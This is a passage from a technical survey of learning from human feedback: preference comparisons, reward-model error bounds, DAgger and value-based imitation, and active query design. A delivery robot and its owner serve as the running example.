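where the error is the typical mistake in the reward difference between the compared items. The number of items doesn't appear. When choices are close to even, the average squared mistake is about 4/n times the number of unknowns. To reduce the typical mistake to 0.1 points, the robot needs about 40,000 comparisons if 100 trips have unrelated scores, but about 4,000 if ten weights determine all the scores.

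Saha and Rajkumar (2018), in *Ranking with Features*, prove a similar reduction in the number of comparisons needed. Known methods that don't use features need on the order of N·log N comparisons to rank N items. Saha and Rajkumar's method uses features and needs on the order of α·log α, where α is the number of items whose features can't be worked out from one another. They also prove a matching lower bound.

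Features can also link groups of options that the person never compares with each other. In an example adapted from Li and Xu, the owner compares a trip that is quiet and avoids the carpet with one that is noisy and crosses it. This gives the sum of the weights on noise and carpet. She then compares a trip that is only noisy with one that only crosses the carpet, which gives their difference. The two pairs have no trip in common, but together they determine both weights.

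However, if both trips in every pair cross the same amount of carpet, the answers fit any carpet weight equally well. The weight cancels out while the robot chooses between trips that cross equal amounts of carpet, but a wrong weight can do great harm once the robot has to choose between a short trip over the carpet and a long one around it. Zhu and colleagues therefore measure the error in the directions that the comparisons cover, and the error in other directions can be large even when that measure is small.

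Comparisons can also cover the features unevenly. Li and Xu prove a minimax lower bound on the total squared error in the weights, which means that no method of analysing the answers can guarantee a smaller error. Once n is large enough, the bound is of order σ²/n times the trace of W⁻¹, where W is a matrix that averages the products of the feature differences over all the comparisons. Suppose each of 1,000 comparisons varies either noise or carpet by one unit. If 500 vary each feature, the bound is proportional to 1/500 + 1/500 = 0.004. If 990 vary noise and 10 vary carpet, it is proportional to 1/990 + 1/10 = 0.101, about 25 times as much.

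### From estimated rewards to behaviour

As in the offline setting of Zhao and colleagues, a robot that maximises its estimated reward may choose a trip whose reward it has overestimated by chance. Suppose the owner has compared the corridor with the ramp 1,000 times and the ramp with the goods lift once. The corridor and the ramp are equally good, and the goods lift is 1 point worse. With σ = 1, she has a 27% chance of picking the lift in that single comparison. If she does, maximum likelihood gives the lift the highest score its assumptions allow, and the robot takes the lift on every trip, losing 1 point each time. Its average shortfall is therefore at least 0.27 points per trip, however many more times she compares the corridor with the ramp.

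Zhu and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the comparisons cover the best action well. In a task with four actions, the expected shortfall of an agent that trusts its maximum likelihood estimate never falls below 0.1, whatever the number of comparisons. A pessimistic agent avoids the problem:

1. It estimates the weights by maximum likelihood.
2. It finds all the weights that are reasonably consistent with the answers.
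3. It rates each policy by its value under the least favourable of these weights, relative to a reference point such as the most common item in the data.
4. It chooses the policy with the best rating.

The reference point is needed because comparisons show only differences. In the example, the least favourable weights make the goods lift much worse than the ramp, so the robot avoids the lift.

The shortfall of the pessimistic agent is at most of order Λ·√(d/n), where Λ measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy. Zhu and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. The comparisons need not cover bad policies, but if they miss the best one, the theorem guarantees only that the agent will do nearly as well as any policy they do cover. A bound of the same form holds for comparisons of whole runs, with features summed over each run.

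### When rewards differ widely

The constants in these bounds depend on how strongly people can favor one item over another. Zhu and colleagues' upper bound on the number of comparisons grows as 1/γ², where p is the chance of picking the better item and γ is the smallest value of p(1 − p) that their assumptions allow. γ is about 0.2 if the largest difference in reward is 1 point, but below 0.007 if it is 5 points, which makes the bound nearly 900 times as large.

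*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains where this exponential growth comes from. Suppose two routes are 8 and 10 points better than the stairs, so the owner picks them over the stairs 99.97% and 99.995% of the time, respectively. If she compares each route with the stairs 10,000 times, she picks the stairs about three times against the worse route and usually once or not at all against the better one, so the robot can barely tell the routes apart. If she compares the two routes directly, she picks the better one 88% of the time. Chen and colleagues show that if a method keeps replacing the weaker option in the comparison, the number of answers it needs grows only polynomially with the range of rewards, but it has to choose pairs as it learns.

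With a fixed set of comparisons, exponential growth in the number needed can be unavoidable. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) study a language model that generates both answers in each pair before training starts. If it gives the same answer 99.9% of the time, only about two pairs in 1,000 contain any other answer, and the rest provide no information because their two answers are identical. For the worst starting model, they prove that the error in the learned distribution of answers is at least of order eᴿ/n, up to a ceiling, where n is the number of comparisons and R limits how far the target can be from the starting model. They note that the coverage factor, which is eᴿ in this worst case, may be much smaller in other problems.

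Li and Xu show that if the size of rewards is unlimited, every method has an infinite worst-case error in the weights for any fixed set of questions. If the owner always picks the quieter trip, the best-fitting weight on noise is infinite, as it is for a demonstrator who makes no mistakes. Researchers often add a penalty for large weights, but the size of the estimate then depends mostly on the penalty. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also gives a lower bound for a limited number of comparisons. The bound depends on the randomness in the answers relative to how much the true rewards vary.

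### Comparisons and demonstrations for the same goal

One demonstration usually narrows down the goal more than one comparison does. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* tested five randomly chosen demonstrations against five randomly chosen comparisons in a small simulated task. The demonstrations left a smaller set of possible reward functions, though the paper found the reverse for unlimited feedback. But counting by item favours demonstrations, because one demonstration can involve 20 decisions and take minutes, while a comparison gives at most one bit of information and may take seconds.

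People also make comparisons faster than they give numerical ratings. Shah and colleagues gave workers seven tasks, such as judging the pitch of piano notes, and asked half the workers for comparisons and half for numbers. The median time for comparisons was 44% to 73% of that for numbers. On six of the seven tasks, the direct comparisons also contained fewer errors or disagreements than comparisons the researchers derived from the numbers. However, *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) proves that ranking several solutions to a problem takes far fewer scores than comparisons. The proof assumes exact scores, though, and in the experiments another language model supplies them.

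Demonstrating takes skill, but theorems about ideal demonstrators don't account for it. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) tested this with a robot arm that had to reach a target while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Participants steered the arm with a keyboard. Each taught one system with five demonstrations and another, called DemPref, with both demonstrations and comparisons. The researchers chose the amounts so that a simulated person would teach both systems about equally well. According to *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), 15 people took part.

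The participants rated the robot trained with DemPref as significantly better at the task and preferred that method. The simulation had predicted a tie, and a likely reason for the difference is that real people demonstrated less well than the simulated person. The participants did not find DemPref easier to use, and *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* reports that several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each question. The study shows the value of adding comparisons to demonstrations, but it doesn't test comparisons alone.

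Demonstrations can work better than comparisons for writing tasks, because many people can write an email in the style they want. In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) had one of the researchers teach a language model the same goal with four demonstrations and with more than 500 comparisons. They found demonstrations about ten times as efficient. Demonstrations would also take less time if writing an email takes five minutes and a comparison takes 30 seconds, since four demonstrations would take 20 minutes and 500 comparisons over four hours. The result may not hold for other people or tasks, because the test had only one annotator. Their method gets more from each demonstration by treating it as better than anything the model writes, which produces any number of comparisons without further human answers.

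Comparisons have a clear advantage when the person can recognise a good result but can't produce one. For example, an owner may be unable to use a keyboard to steer the robot through a narrow door with a tall stack of parcels, but she can still pick the better of two attempts. The robot has to make at least one decent attempt, though, or she would only be ranking failures. A single rough demonstration can give it a starting point.

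Neither demonstrations nor comparisons help much if the robot lacks a feature the person cares about. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) simulated 500 people who each gave one demonstration and then ten comparisons. When DemPref had only two of the three relevant features, it got worse with more comparisons because it treated answers about the missing feature as preferences about the other two.

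### Reward models for language models

Zhu and colleagues describe how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a 2022 language model. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, and a person ranked them. OpenAI used maximum likelihood to train a reward model, a network that scores answers, on these rankings. It then trained the language model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty that kept the language model close to its original behaviour. Zhu and colleagues see this penalty as a form of pessimism, since it keeps the model near answers that the comparisons cover. Direct preference optimisation, a common alternative, uses the same logistic formula but trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

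OpenAI split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs, but their results are not independent, because there are only 24 possible rankings and so at most 4.6 bits of information. Zhu and colleagues prove that splitting still leads to the right weights, but that using the whole ranking is more accurate when there are many rankings. People usually compare answers to the same prompt, so their comparisons determine the reward only up to an added constant for each prompt. This constant doesn't affect which answer to a prompt is best.

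Many newer methods collect fresh comparisons as the model changes, often from another AI system instead of people. Kim and colleagues warn that repeated training on one AI judge's answers can lead to overfitting. Collecting many AI judgements also adds no evidence about human goals unless the judge shares those goals.

The theory assumes that one set of scores explains everyone's choices. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones. Fitting the model to their choices gives a single weak preference for short answers, worth 0.4 points at σ = 1. More choices make this estimate more precise, but no rater has that preference. Shaikh and colleagues similarly complain that language models trained on many people's preferences produce output that aligns "with no one in particular".

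Raters who disagree can also produce cycles. If one person ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each person is consistent, but no set of scores can reproduce these majorities. Maximum likelihood gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. One person's answers can form a cycle too, and the model can explain this as random error if it happens occasionally but not if it persists.

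People may also find two answers equally good, or be unable to rank them because each is better in a different way. The standard model gives both of these judgments zero probability, and *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) extends it to allow them. If the form offers only two buttons, these people have to pick an answer anyway, and the data don't show that they had no preference. Asking the same question repeatedly would help reveal such problems. Li and Xu point out that without repeated questions, the recorded frequencies don't reliably estimate how likely each choice is.

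## Asking the demonstrator for actions while the agent practises

A comparison shows the delivery robot which of two trips was better, but not where the worse one went wrong. In the interactive setting, the owner gives the right move for each state the robot reaches while practising, so a practice run of 20 steps provides up to 20 answers. Unlike a demonstration, the practice run covers states the robot reaches by mistake, such as a storeroom the owner would never enter.

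### DAgger

The best-known method of this kind is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011. It works in rounds:

1. The owner demonstrates the task, and the robot trains a policy to copy her.
2. The robot performs the task with this policy and records the states it reaches.
3. The owner gives the move she would have made in each of those states.
4. The robot adds her answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
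5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, the robot keeps the policy that does best on separate test data.

In the early rounds, the owner can also take over for some steps, so the robot doesn't fill its data with states that only a very poor policy would reach.

Behaviour cloning keeps the error rate low in the states the demonstrator visits, whereas DAgger keeps it low in the states the agent visits. How much DAgger helps depends on μ, the most points the agent can lose through a single wrong move if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Foster and colleagues call μ the recoverability parameter. It is about 1 point if the owner can get the robot back on course at once, but as large as H if a wrong move can trap the robot for the rest of the run.

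Ross and colleagues bound the shortfall by handing control to the owner one step earlier at a time. They compare a run in which the robot makes all 20 moves with one in which the owner makes the last move, then the last two, and so on, until she makes them all. Each change matters only if the robot would have made a wrong move at that step, and then it costs at most μ. If the robot's error rate in its own states is q, the total shortfall is at most

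μ · H · q.

For 20 steps and an error rate of 1%, that is 0.2 points if μ = 1 and 4 points if μ = 20, the latter being the same as the H²q bound for behaviour cloning. DAgger needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to μH to find a policy whose error rate is close to the best achievable on the collected states. That best rate may be higher than in behaviour cloning, because the policy has to learn to handle the storeroom as well as the corridors.

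In a test of DAgger on a racing game where a kart can fall off the track, a person supplied the correct steering for each image, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 images. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off. Behaviour cloning didn't improve with more laps, because the person's laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The cloned policy often got stuck right next to an obstacle, where it had no example to follow. DAgger's policy also got stuck at first, but it learned how to get free after the program supplied actions for those states.

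### Why asking doesn't improve the worst case

Rajaraman and colleagues prove that their worst-case bound of order S·H²/N, for a demonstrator who may follow a separate rule at each step, still holds if the agent can ask for her action in every state it reaches. Any wrong move in their hard task leads to a dead state, so the agent learns most from a practice run by making every move she recommends, which produces another demonstration. This is consistent with the guarantee for DAgger, because one wrong move in this task can lose about H in reward, which makes μ about H.

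Foster and colleagues' lower bound of order H/n also holds for agents that ask, even when mistakes are easy to correct. Their task has two states, two actions and two candidate policies, with μ = 1, and the difficulty is again a rare starting state. Suppose a few runs start in the loading bay and stay there for all 20 steps, and only one of two moves earns a point at each step. A single mistake loses 1 point, but a robot that doesn't know the right move may lose all 20. The owner would tell it the move if a practice run started there, but the robot can't choose where it starts, and asking elsewhere doesn't reveal the right move for the loading bay.

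Behaviour cloning already achieves this rate when the demonstrator follows one rule throughout and the agent's candidates include it. Asking can therefore do better only for particular sets of candidate policies, such as those with a separate rule for each step. With separate rules and a shortfall of 1 point, the robot needs about 55,000 demonstrations with behaviour cloning but only about 2,800 practice runs with DAgger if μ = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. With one rule for the whole run, both methods need about 2,800. Foster and colleagues point out that nearly all practical systems use the same network at every step, so they are closer to the one-rule case.

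An agent can sometimes do better by going somewhere the demonstrator never would. In the trolley example, if a trolley always stands in a side corridor that the owner never uses, the robot can drive there and ask whether she would wait or go round. Foster and colleagues construct a task with such a state, in which the number of practice runs needed depends only on the required confidence. DAgger doesn't benefit, because it only visits states it reaches by imitating the demonstrator.

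### Asking for fewer answers

These lower bounds are on the number of runs, not the number of actions the demonstrator must give. In DAgger, the demonstrator gives an action for every state the agent reaches. *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning* (Judah, Fern and Dietterich, 2012) showed how an agent can request actions for selected states instead.

Suppose the owner uses the ramp for parcels below a certain weight and the lift for heavier ones. Under the H²q bound, keeping the worst-case shortfall to 1 point over 20 steps requires an error rate of 1 in 400. Finding the weight limit that precisely takes on the order of 400 random examples, because the robot must wait for parcels close to the limit. If it can choose which weights to ask about, it can halve the range of possible limits with each question and needs only 9 answers. With a separate limit to learn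 at each of the 20 steps, it needs about 8,000 answers with random examples and 180 with chosen ones. Savings this large are possible only for some sets of candidate rules.

The agent also has to decide which states are worth asking about. Judah and colleagues give the example of balancing a bicycle, where it is pointless to ask what to do once a fall is unavoidable. Ideally, the agent would choose from the states that the demonstrator visits, but to generate those it would have to ask her for every move along the way. Their solution is for the agent to use a simulator and its own policy:

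1. It learns what to do at the first step by asking about selected starting states.
2. It simulates that step many times, which costs no answers, to find the states it could be in at the second.
3. It asks about selected states from this group, learns what to do at the second step, and continues in the same way to the end of the run.

Learning a separate policy for every step is impractical for long tasks, so they also analyse a method that learns a single policy and repeatedly improves it on states from its own simulated runs. A practical version of this method did well compared with several alternatives in four test tasks.

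Halving the range works only if the demonstrator's answers are reliable. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) studies a demonstrator whose answers contain random errors. The agent keeps every model of her choices that fits her answers so far reasonably well. In each new state, it asks only if these models disagree enough to leave doubt about which action she prefers, so when it doesn't ask, its choice almost certainly matches her preferred action.

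They first prove bounds for a simpler setting, in which the agent's choices don't affect which situations come next. If the demonstrator's preferred action is always more likely than any other by at least a margin g, the number of answers is at most of order

D · log M / g²,

up to logarithmic factors, however many situations the agent faces. M is the number of candidate models. D, called the eluder dimension, measures how often a new situation can still produce disagreement among models that agree on all the earlier ones. If a model is a weighted sum of d features, D is of order d, but for an arbitrary list of M models it can be as large as M − 1. Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. Sekhari and colleagues give a case with 100 candidate models and 10,000 situations in which any method that asks fewer than 100 questions makes on the order of 100 extra mistakes.

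Sekhari and colleagues extend the method to tasks with many steps and show that, with a noisy demonstrator, an agent that only watches may need a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with H. Their agent has to do as well as the demonstrator would without her errors, while Foster and colleagues' agent has to do as well as she does with them. Because of this difference, the result doesn't contradict Foster and colleagues' finding that asking doesn't improve the worst case, even though that finding also covers demonstrators who choose at random.

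For example, suppose the owner makes the right move 75% of the time, and each right move leads to a place the robot can't reach any other way. Only about one in 315 of her 20-step runs follows the right route to the end, and only about one in 100,000 of her 40-step runs. A robot that practises can return to the same junction several times, ask each time, follow the majority of her answers and move on to the next junction. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, Sekhari and colleagues' method matched the performance of methods that always ask, with far fewer questions.

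### Learning values instead of moves

The results showing that watching does as well as asking depend on the assumption that the agent's candidates include the demonstrator's policy. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the candidates include the demonstrator's value function. This function gives, for each state and action, the average total reward for the rest of the run if the agent takes that action and the demonstrator then takes over.

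A value function can be much simpler than a policy. If two doors are equally good, an owner may choose between them by habit, or according to the colour of the parcel. Her policy includes these patterns, but her value function only needs to give both doors the same value. Joshi and colleagues applied a similar idea to single-step tasks in which a question has many correct answers.

Suppose deliveries start in one of many lobbies, each with two doors. One door leads to an east room and the other to a west room, but which door leads where varies by lobby. In each room, one of two moves delivers the parcel. The owner knows the right move in both rooms but always goes through the east one. Both doors are equally good for her, so the robot is unsure only about which move works in the west room. This leaves two candidate value functions.

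The recordings never show the west room, so a robot that only watches them must learn the right door for each lobby separately. In an unfamiliar lobby, it may end up in the west room and make the wrong move. A robot that practises can go into the west room once and ask the demonstrator what to do there. It can then use either door in every lobby, including those it has never seen.

Viano and colleagues prove that this difficulty affects every method that relies on recordings alone. Even with two-step runs and two candidate value functions, the number of demonstrations needed can grow in proportion to the number of states divided by ε. Methods that choose actions only according to candidate value functions can do even worse, losing a quarter of the reward however many recordings they have. This happens even with a single lobby, because they choose equally good doors equally often, so they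 enter the west room half the time and then make the wrong move there half the time.

For tasks with more than one step, the table shows whether the number of observations can depend on the logarithm of the number of candidates instead of the number of states.

| The agent's candidates include | Watching | Asking while practising |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator's policy | Yes | Yes |
| Her value function, but not necessarily her policy | Not in general | Yes |
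| The reward function only | Not in general | Not in general |

The negative results and this positive one therefore differ in whether they assume the agent can represent the demonstrator's policy. Asking her for actions doesn't improve the worst case in general if the agent can represent her policy, but it may be essential if the agent can represent only her value function.

The last row holds even if the agent knows the reward function exactly. A robot that knows its owner wants the parcel in the east room still doesn't know which door leads there. It has to find out by trying the doors or asking her, and the number of runs this takes can grow with the number of lobbies.

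### The OVI algorithm

Viano and colleagues' method, OVI (on-policy value-based imitation), learns what to do one step at a time, starting with the first. At each step, it works as follows:

1. The robot performs the task many times, using what it has learned for the earlier steps, and stops at the current one. The owner gives her move in each state where it stops.
2. The robot starts with a policy that picks moves at random.
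3. It finds the candidate value function under which the owner's moves look best compared with its own.
4. It makes the moves that this function rates highly more likely.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 many times and adopts the average of the resulting policies.

The robot's shortfall is the average difference in value between the owner's move and its own at each step, summed over the run. The difference is measured by the owner's true value function in the states the robot reaches. The robot doesn't know which candidate is the true one, but a difference that is small under the least favourable candidate is also small under the true one. Learning the steps in order matters because the states the robot reaches at one step depend only on its earlier moves, which are already fixed.

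With K candidate value functions and a maximum total reward of V, OVI needs on the order of

H⁵ · V⁴ · log A · log(K/δ) / ε⁴

answers, up to logarithmic factors. For the robot, with a trillion candidates, a shortfall of 1 point and 95% confidence, that is about 22 trillion. A variant that reuses answers needs on the order of H³·V²·log(K/δ)/ε², or about 100 million, but the bound on its practice runs is as large as the first formula. By comparison, the 2,800 demonstrations that behaviour cloning needs contain 56,000 moves. The theorem's main contribution is to show that neither the number of states nor the complexity of the demonstrator's policy has to enter the bound. It isn't a practical estimate, and a robot that can represent its owner's policy would do better to watch her.

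Joshi and colleagues' method has to search through all possible answers, a computational problem they left open for language models. OVI may also help here, because it would choose one word at a time. But the model must be able to represent the value of a partial answer, and the demonstrator must say how she would continue answers the model has begun. Viano and colleagues haven't tested OVI on language models.

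### Experiments with small networks

The researchers tested OVI on four simulated control tasks, using a simplified version that learns one policy for all steps. The demonstrator was a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units each, trained by reinforcement learning. The agents' networks also had two hidden layers, but with 2 to 64 units in each, because the researchers assumed that a smaller network is less able to represent the demonstrator's policy. Agents that only watched received 10 demonstrations, and agents that asked for actions received answers over 10 rounds of practice. The researchers repeated each test with 50 random seeds.

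When the agent's network had 64 units per layer, behaviour cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks, but they got worse as the network shrank. OVI did best overall at every size and still performed well with only 2 units per layer. An earlier method that learns values from recordings alone generally deteriorated faster than OVI, so learning values does not by itself explain OVI's results. The demonstrators were all networks that could answer any number of questions consistently, which people can't do.

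In another experiment, Viano and colleagues compared OVI with DAgger on an artificial task much like the one with the lobbies, where the demonstrator can choose among a huge number of equally good policies. OVI's shortfall fell much faster than DAgger's. DAgger's behaviour gradually became more like the demonstrator's, while OVI's stayed just as different, even when OVI was earning almost as much reward as she did.

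## Choosing which tasks and comparisons to ask about

An agent that asks its owner which action to take while it practises can only ask about states it reaches. If it can also design the task, or pick the two runs its owner compares, it can aim each question at what it doesn't yet know. Theorems about these choices are stated in terms of the number of human answers or demonstrations needed, and the guaranteed savings range from none to enormous.

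### Finding a threshold

In the earlier example, the owner uses the ramp for parcels below a certain weight and the lift for heavier ones. Suppose parcel weights are spread evenly from 0 to 20 kg, and the robot may be wrong about at most a fraction ε of parcels. If it only watches, it can set its limit at the heaviest parcel it has seen go up the ramp. Its error then exceeds ε only if it has seen no parcel in the band of weights just below the owner's limit that contains a fraction ε of all parcels. The chance of that after n examples is (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the robot needs about ln(1/δ)/ε examples to keep the chance below δ. No method that only watches can improve on the order 1/ε, because the recordings don't show where the owner's limit lies between the heaviest parcel on the ramp and the lightest in the lift.

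A robot that can ask questions first asks about a 10 kg parcel, then halves the range of possible limits with each answer, so it needs log₂(1/ε) questions.

| Acceptable error rate | Random examples (95% confidence) | Chosen questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 4 |
| 1% | 299 | 7 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10 |

These savings depend on reliable answers. If the owner answers wrongly 10% of the time whatever the weight, the robot can ask each of the seven questions 10 times and take the majority answer, which requires 70 answers in total. The number of answers needed still grows only slowly as ε shrinks.

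But binary search asks mostly about nearly equal options, where people make more errors. Suppose the owner follows the logistic rule with β = 1, her limit is 10 kg, and the lift gains 1 point over the ramp for each extra kilogram. To find the limit with a standard error of 0.1 kg, the robot needs about 400 answers about parcels close to 10 kg, or about 2,000 random examples. Halving the error takes four times as many answers or examples, so choosing the questions still reduces the number needed only by a factor of five. Mistakes near the limit also matter less, since a wrong choice for a parcel 0.1 kg from it loses only 0.1 points.

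Most guarantees for active learning rely on assumptions that rule out this kind of noise, according to Yinglun Zhu's dissertation, *Interactive Machine Learning* (2023). Zhu shows that an agent can keep the exponential savings without those assumptions if it may decline to decide uncertain cases at a controlled penalty. For example, the robot could leave parcels of around 10 kg for its owner.

The agent also needs more answers when there are more unknown weights. By the counting bound, d unknown weights take at least d·log₂(1/ε) yes-or-no answers, and the agent gets close to that only if it can always find a question that splits the remaining candidates about evenly. Sometimes no such question exists. For example, if the owner behaves normally in 99 of 100 rooms and the exception could be any room, asking about one room usually rules out only that room. The agent may need 99 questions, whatever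 order it asks them in.

### Tasks that the agent designs

Amin and colleagues use binary search to find a whole reward function by varying the known task reward that the owner adds to her own. For example, an agent that is allowed to design the tasks can use a simulated building with ten rooms and a charging dock. In each room, the owner can stay or go to the dock, which has no exit. Adding the same constant to all her rewards wouldn't change her choices, so the agent sets her reward for the dock to zero. Her reward for each room is between −1 and 1.

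Say her reward for the post room is 0.3. The first task adds nothing, and she stays, so the reward is at least 0. The second task adds a penalty of 0.5 for being in the post room, and she leaves, so the reward is at most 0.5. The third adds a penalty of 0.25, and she stays, so the reward is between 0.25 and 0.5. After seven tasks the range is 0.016 wide, and its midpoint is within 0.01 of her true reward.

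The agent runs this search in every room at once, with a different penalty or bonus in each, so seven tasks are enough for any number of rooms. By Amin and colleagues' theorem, the number of demonstrations needed is of order log(1/ε), regardless of the number of states. But each demonstration shows the owner's choice in all ten rooms, so the agent receives 70 answers. This is close to the minimum, since the counting bound requires at least 66 bits for ten rewards at this accuracy. If a demonstration were a single run, it would show her choice only in the room where it started, and the agent would need 70 runs.

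The theorem assumes the owner always makes the better choice. But by the seventh task, staying and leaving differ by at most 0.016 points per step, so a person who follows the logistic rule would choose almost at random.

An agent working in a real building may be able to change the task rewards but not the floor plan. Amin and colleagues show that it can still identify the reward function if the owner's possible policies differ enough in how they divide her time among the states. The number of tasks is then of order d²·log(d/ε), and the accuracy gets worse as the policies become more alike.

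### Tasks that the agent can't choose

Usually the work that needs doing determines the tasks. An agent that gets the same delivery every day may never learn its owner's whole reward function, but after one demonstration it doesn't need to. Amin and colleagues therefore count mistakes, meaning tasks in which the agent's average reward per step falls more than ε short of the best possible. Their method works as follows:

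1. The agent keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that contains all the reward functions it still considers possible.
2. In each task, it acts as if the reward function at the centre were the true one.
3. If it makes a mistake, the owner shows it the policy she wanted. Her policy must be better than the agent's under the true reward function, and this rules out the half of the ellipsoid on one side of a cut through the centre.
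4. The agent draws the smallest ellipsoid that contains the other half, and continues with that.

The new ellipsoid bulges beyond the half it encloses, so its volume is much more than half the old one. With d unknown rewards, the proof guarantees only that the volume shrinks by a factor of e^(1/(2(d + 1))), which for d = 10 means a reduction of 4.4% per mistake. The true reward function and its close neighbours always stay inside, so the shrinking has to stop. The number of mistakes is at most

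2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d/ε),

which is of order d²·log(d/ε). For ten rewards and ε = 0.01, that is about 1,570 mistakes, however many tasks the agent faces. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, d is the number of features instead of the number of states.

Amin and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee fewer than order d·log(1/ε) mistakes. In a sequence of tasks that forces this many mistakes, each task concerns one room, and its task reward makes staying and leaving equally likely to be right given what the agent has learned. The agent is wrong half the time, and each answer halves the range for that room. Going through ten rooms about seven times produces roughly 35 mistakes. The worst case for the best method is between 35 and 1,570 mistakes, and the ratio between these bounds grows with d.

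Neither number counts all of the owner's work, since she must also check the agent's policy in every task to notice mistakes, and show a whole policy each time she corrects one. If she shows single runs instead, Amin and colleagues have her start from the state where the agent went wrong, because a run from the usual starting point might never reach it. A single run depends partly on chance, so the agent averages many corrections before each cut. With ten rewards and ε = 0.01, each cut takes about 3,500 corrections, which raises the guarantee into the millions.

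### Asking where the candidates disagree

An agent that can't change its environment can still choose which states to ask about. Melo and Lopes's *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the agent a finite list of candidate reward functions, each with a probability. The agent works out the best action in every state under each candidate, then usually asks the human about the state where the candidates are most evenly divided. The answer raises the probability of the candidates that agree with it and lowers the others without eliminating them, since the answer may be wrong.

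After t questions, the chance of picking the wrong candidate is provably at most M·(1 − λ)ᵗ, where M is the number of candidates and λ depends on the error rate and on how evenly the questions can divide the candidates. The robot has to assume a higher error rate than the real one. Suppose there are two moves in each state, the owner errs 10% of the time, and the robot assumes 25%. In the best case λ is then 0.1, and reaching 95% confidence takes about 88 questions for 500 candidates and about 290 for the 1.1 trillion possible lists of ten weights. The number of questions still grows logarithmically with the number of candidates, as in binary search, because the error rate doesn't rise as the robot gets closer to the answer.

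The best case also requires a restricted list of candidate reward functions. If the reward function can be anything, the owner's move in one state gives no information about her move in another, so the agent must ask about every state. Melo and Lopes expect the order of the questions to make a negligible difference in this case. Their bound may also guarantee nothing when several actions can be equally good, so they settle for finding one good action in each state.

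In the experiments, the agent chose among 500 random reward functions in random environments with 10 states and asked 100 questions of a demonstrator who was right 90% of the time. The method learned slightly faster than two other active methods, but the differences had little effect on how well the agent performed the task. One of the two, which calculated the expected gain from every possible question, took far longer to run.

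### Expected information gain

Disagreement about the best action is a rough guide to a question's value. Expected information gain is a more precise measure. It is the uncertainty in the owner's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew her goal. Suppose the agent considers two questions and thinks she is equally likely to answer each one either way, so its uncertainty about each answer is 1 bit. For the first question, she is indifferent under every candidate goal, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. For the second, half of the candidate goals make one answer 95% likely and the other half make the opposite answer 95% likely, so the gain is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits.

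Bajgar and colleagues use this measure to decide where a demonstration should start. Their agent draws a sample of reward functions that fit the evidence so far and simulates the runs each would produce from a given starting state. It then compares each run's probability under its own reward function with its average probability under the whole sample. The more these differ on average, the more a real demonstration from that state should reveal.

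They tested it on the 6-by-6 grid with the jail cell, where three kinds of terrain had unknown rewards between −100 and 0, and on a 7-by-7 grid with a separate random reward in every cell. They repeated the tests with 10 and 16 random sets of rewards. On both grids, the agent's uncertainty fell faster than with random starting states, and its learned policy earned more reward. A simpler rule, which starts wherever the agent is least sure how valuable the actions are, beat random choice at first on the smaller grid but then fell behind it. On the larger grid, the simpler rule had no advantage even at the start.

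Choosing a question took about 6 seconds of computation, and updating the agent's beliefs took another 20, which would be a long wait between questions for a person. The environments were tiny, and the demonstrators were simulated.

### Designing comparisons

To choose comparisons, many researchers have borrowed rules from the statistics of experimental design. D-optimal design minimises the volume of the region of plausible weights. G-optimal design minimises the largest uncertainty in any predicted difference. In the earlier example of 1,000 comparisons that vary either noise or carpet, both rules give 500 of each when choices are close to even. A split of 990 to 10 makes the plausible region about five times as large and the variance of the most uncertain prediction 50 times as large.

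Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that both rules depend only on how wide the uncertainty is, not on where it lies. Suppose the robot estimates that a quiet trip is between 2 and 8 points better than a noisy one, and that avoiding the carpet is worth between −0.5 and 1 point. The first range is four times as wide, so both rules would select a question about noise. But the owner prefers the quiet trip at every value in that range, while the robot doesn't yet know whether she prefers to avoid the carpet.

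Their goal is to predict the preferred option correctly in every pair from a fixed pool. But the width of the first range matters if the robot later has to weigh noise against carpet in a pair from outside the pool.

The objective follows from that goal. Let z be the list of feature differences in a pair, θ the true weights and H(λ) the average information per question when a share λ of the questions goes to each pair. The ideal shares minimise the largest value, over all pairs, of

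zᵀH(λ)⁻¹z / (zᵀθ)².

The numerator measures the uncertainty in a pair's reward difference, and the denominator is the square of that difference. G-optimal design uses nearly the same formula without the denominator.

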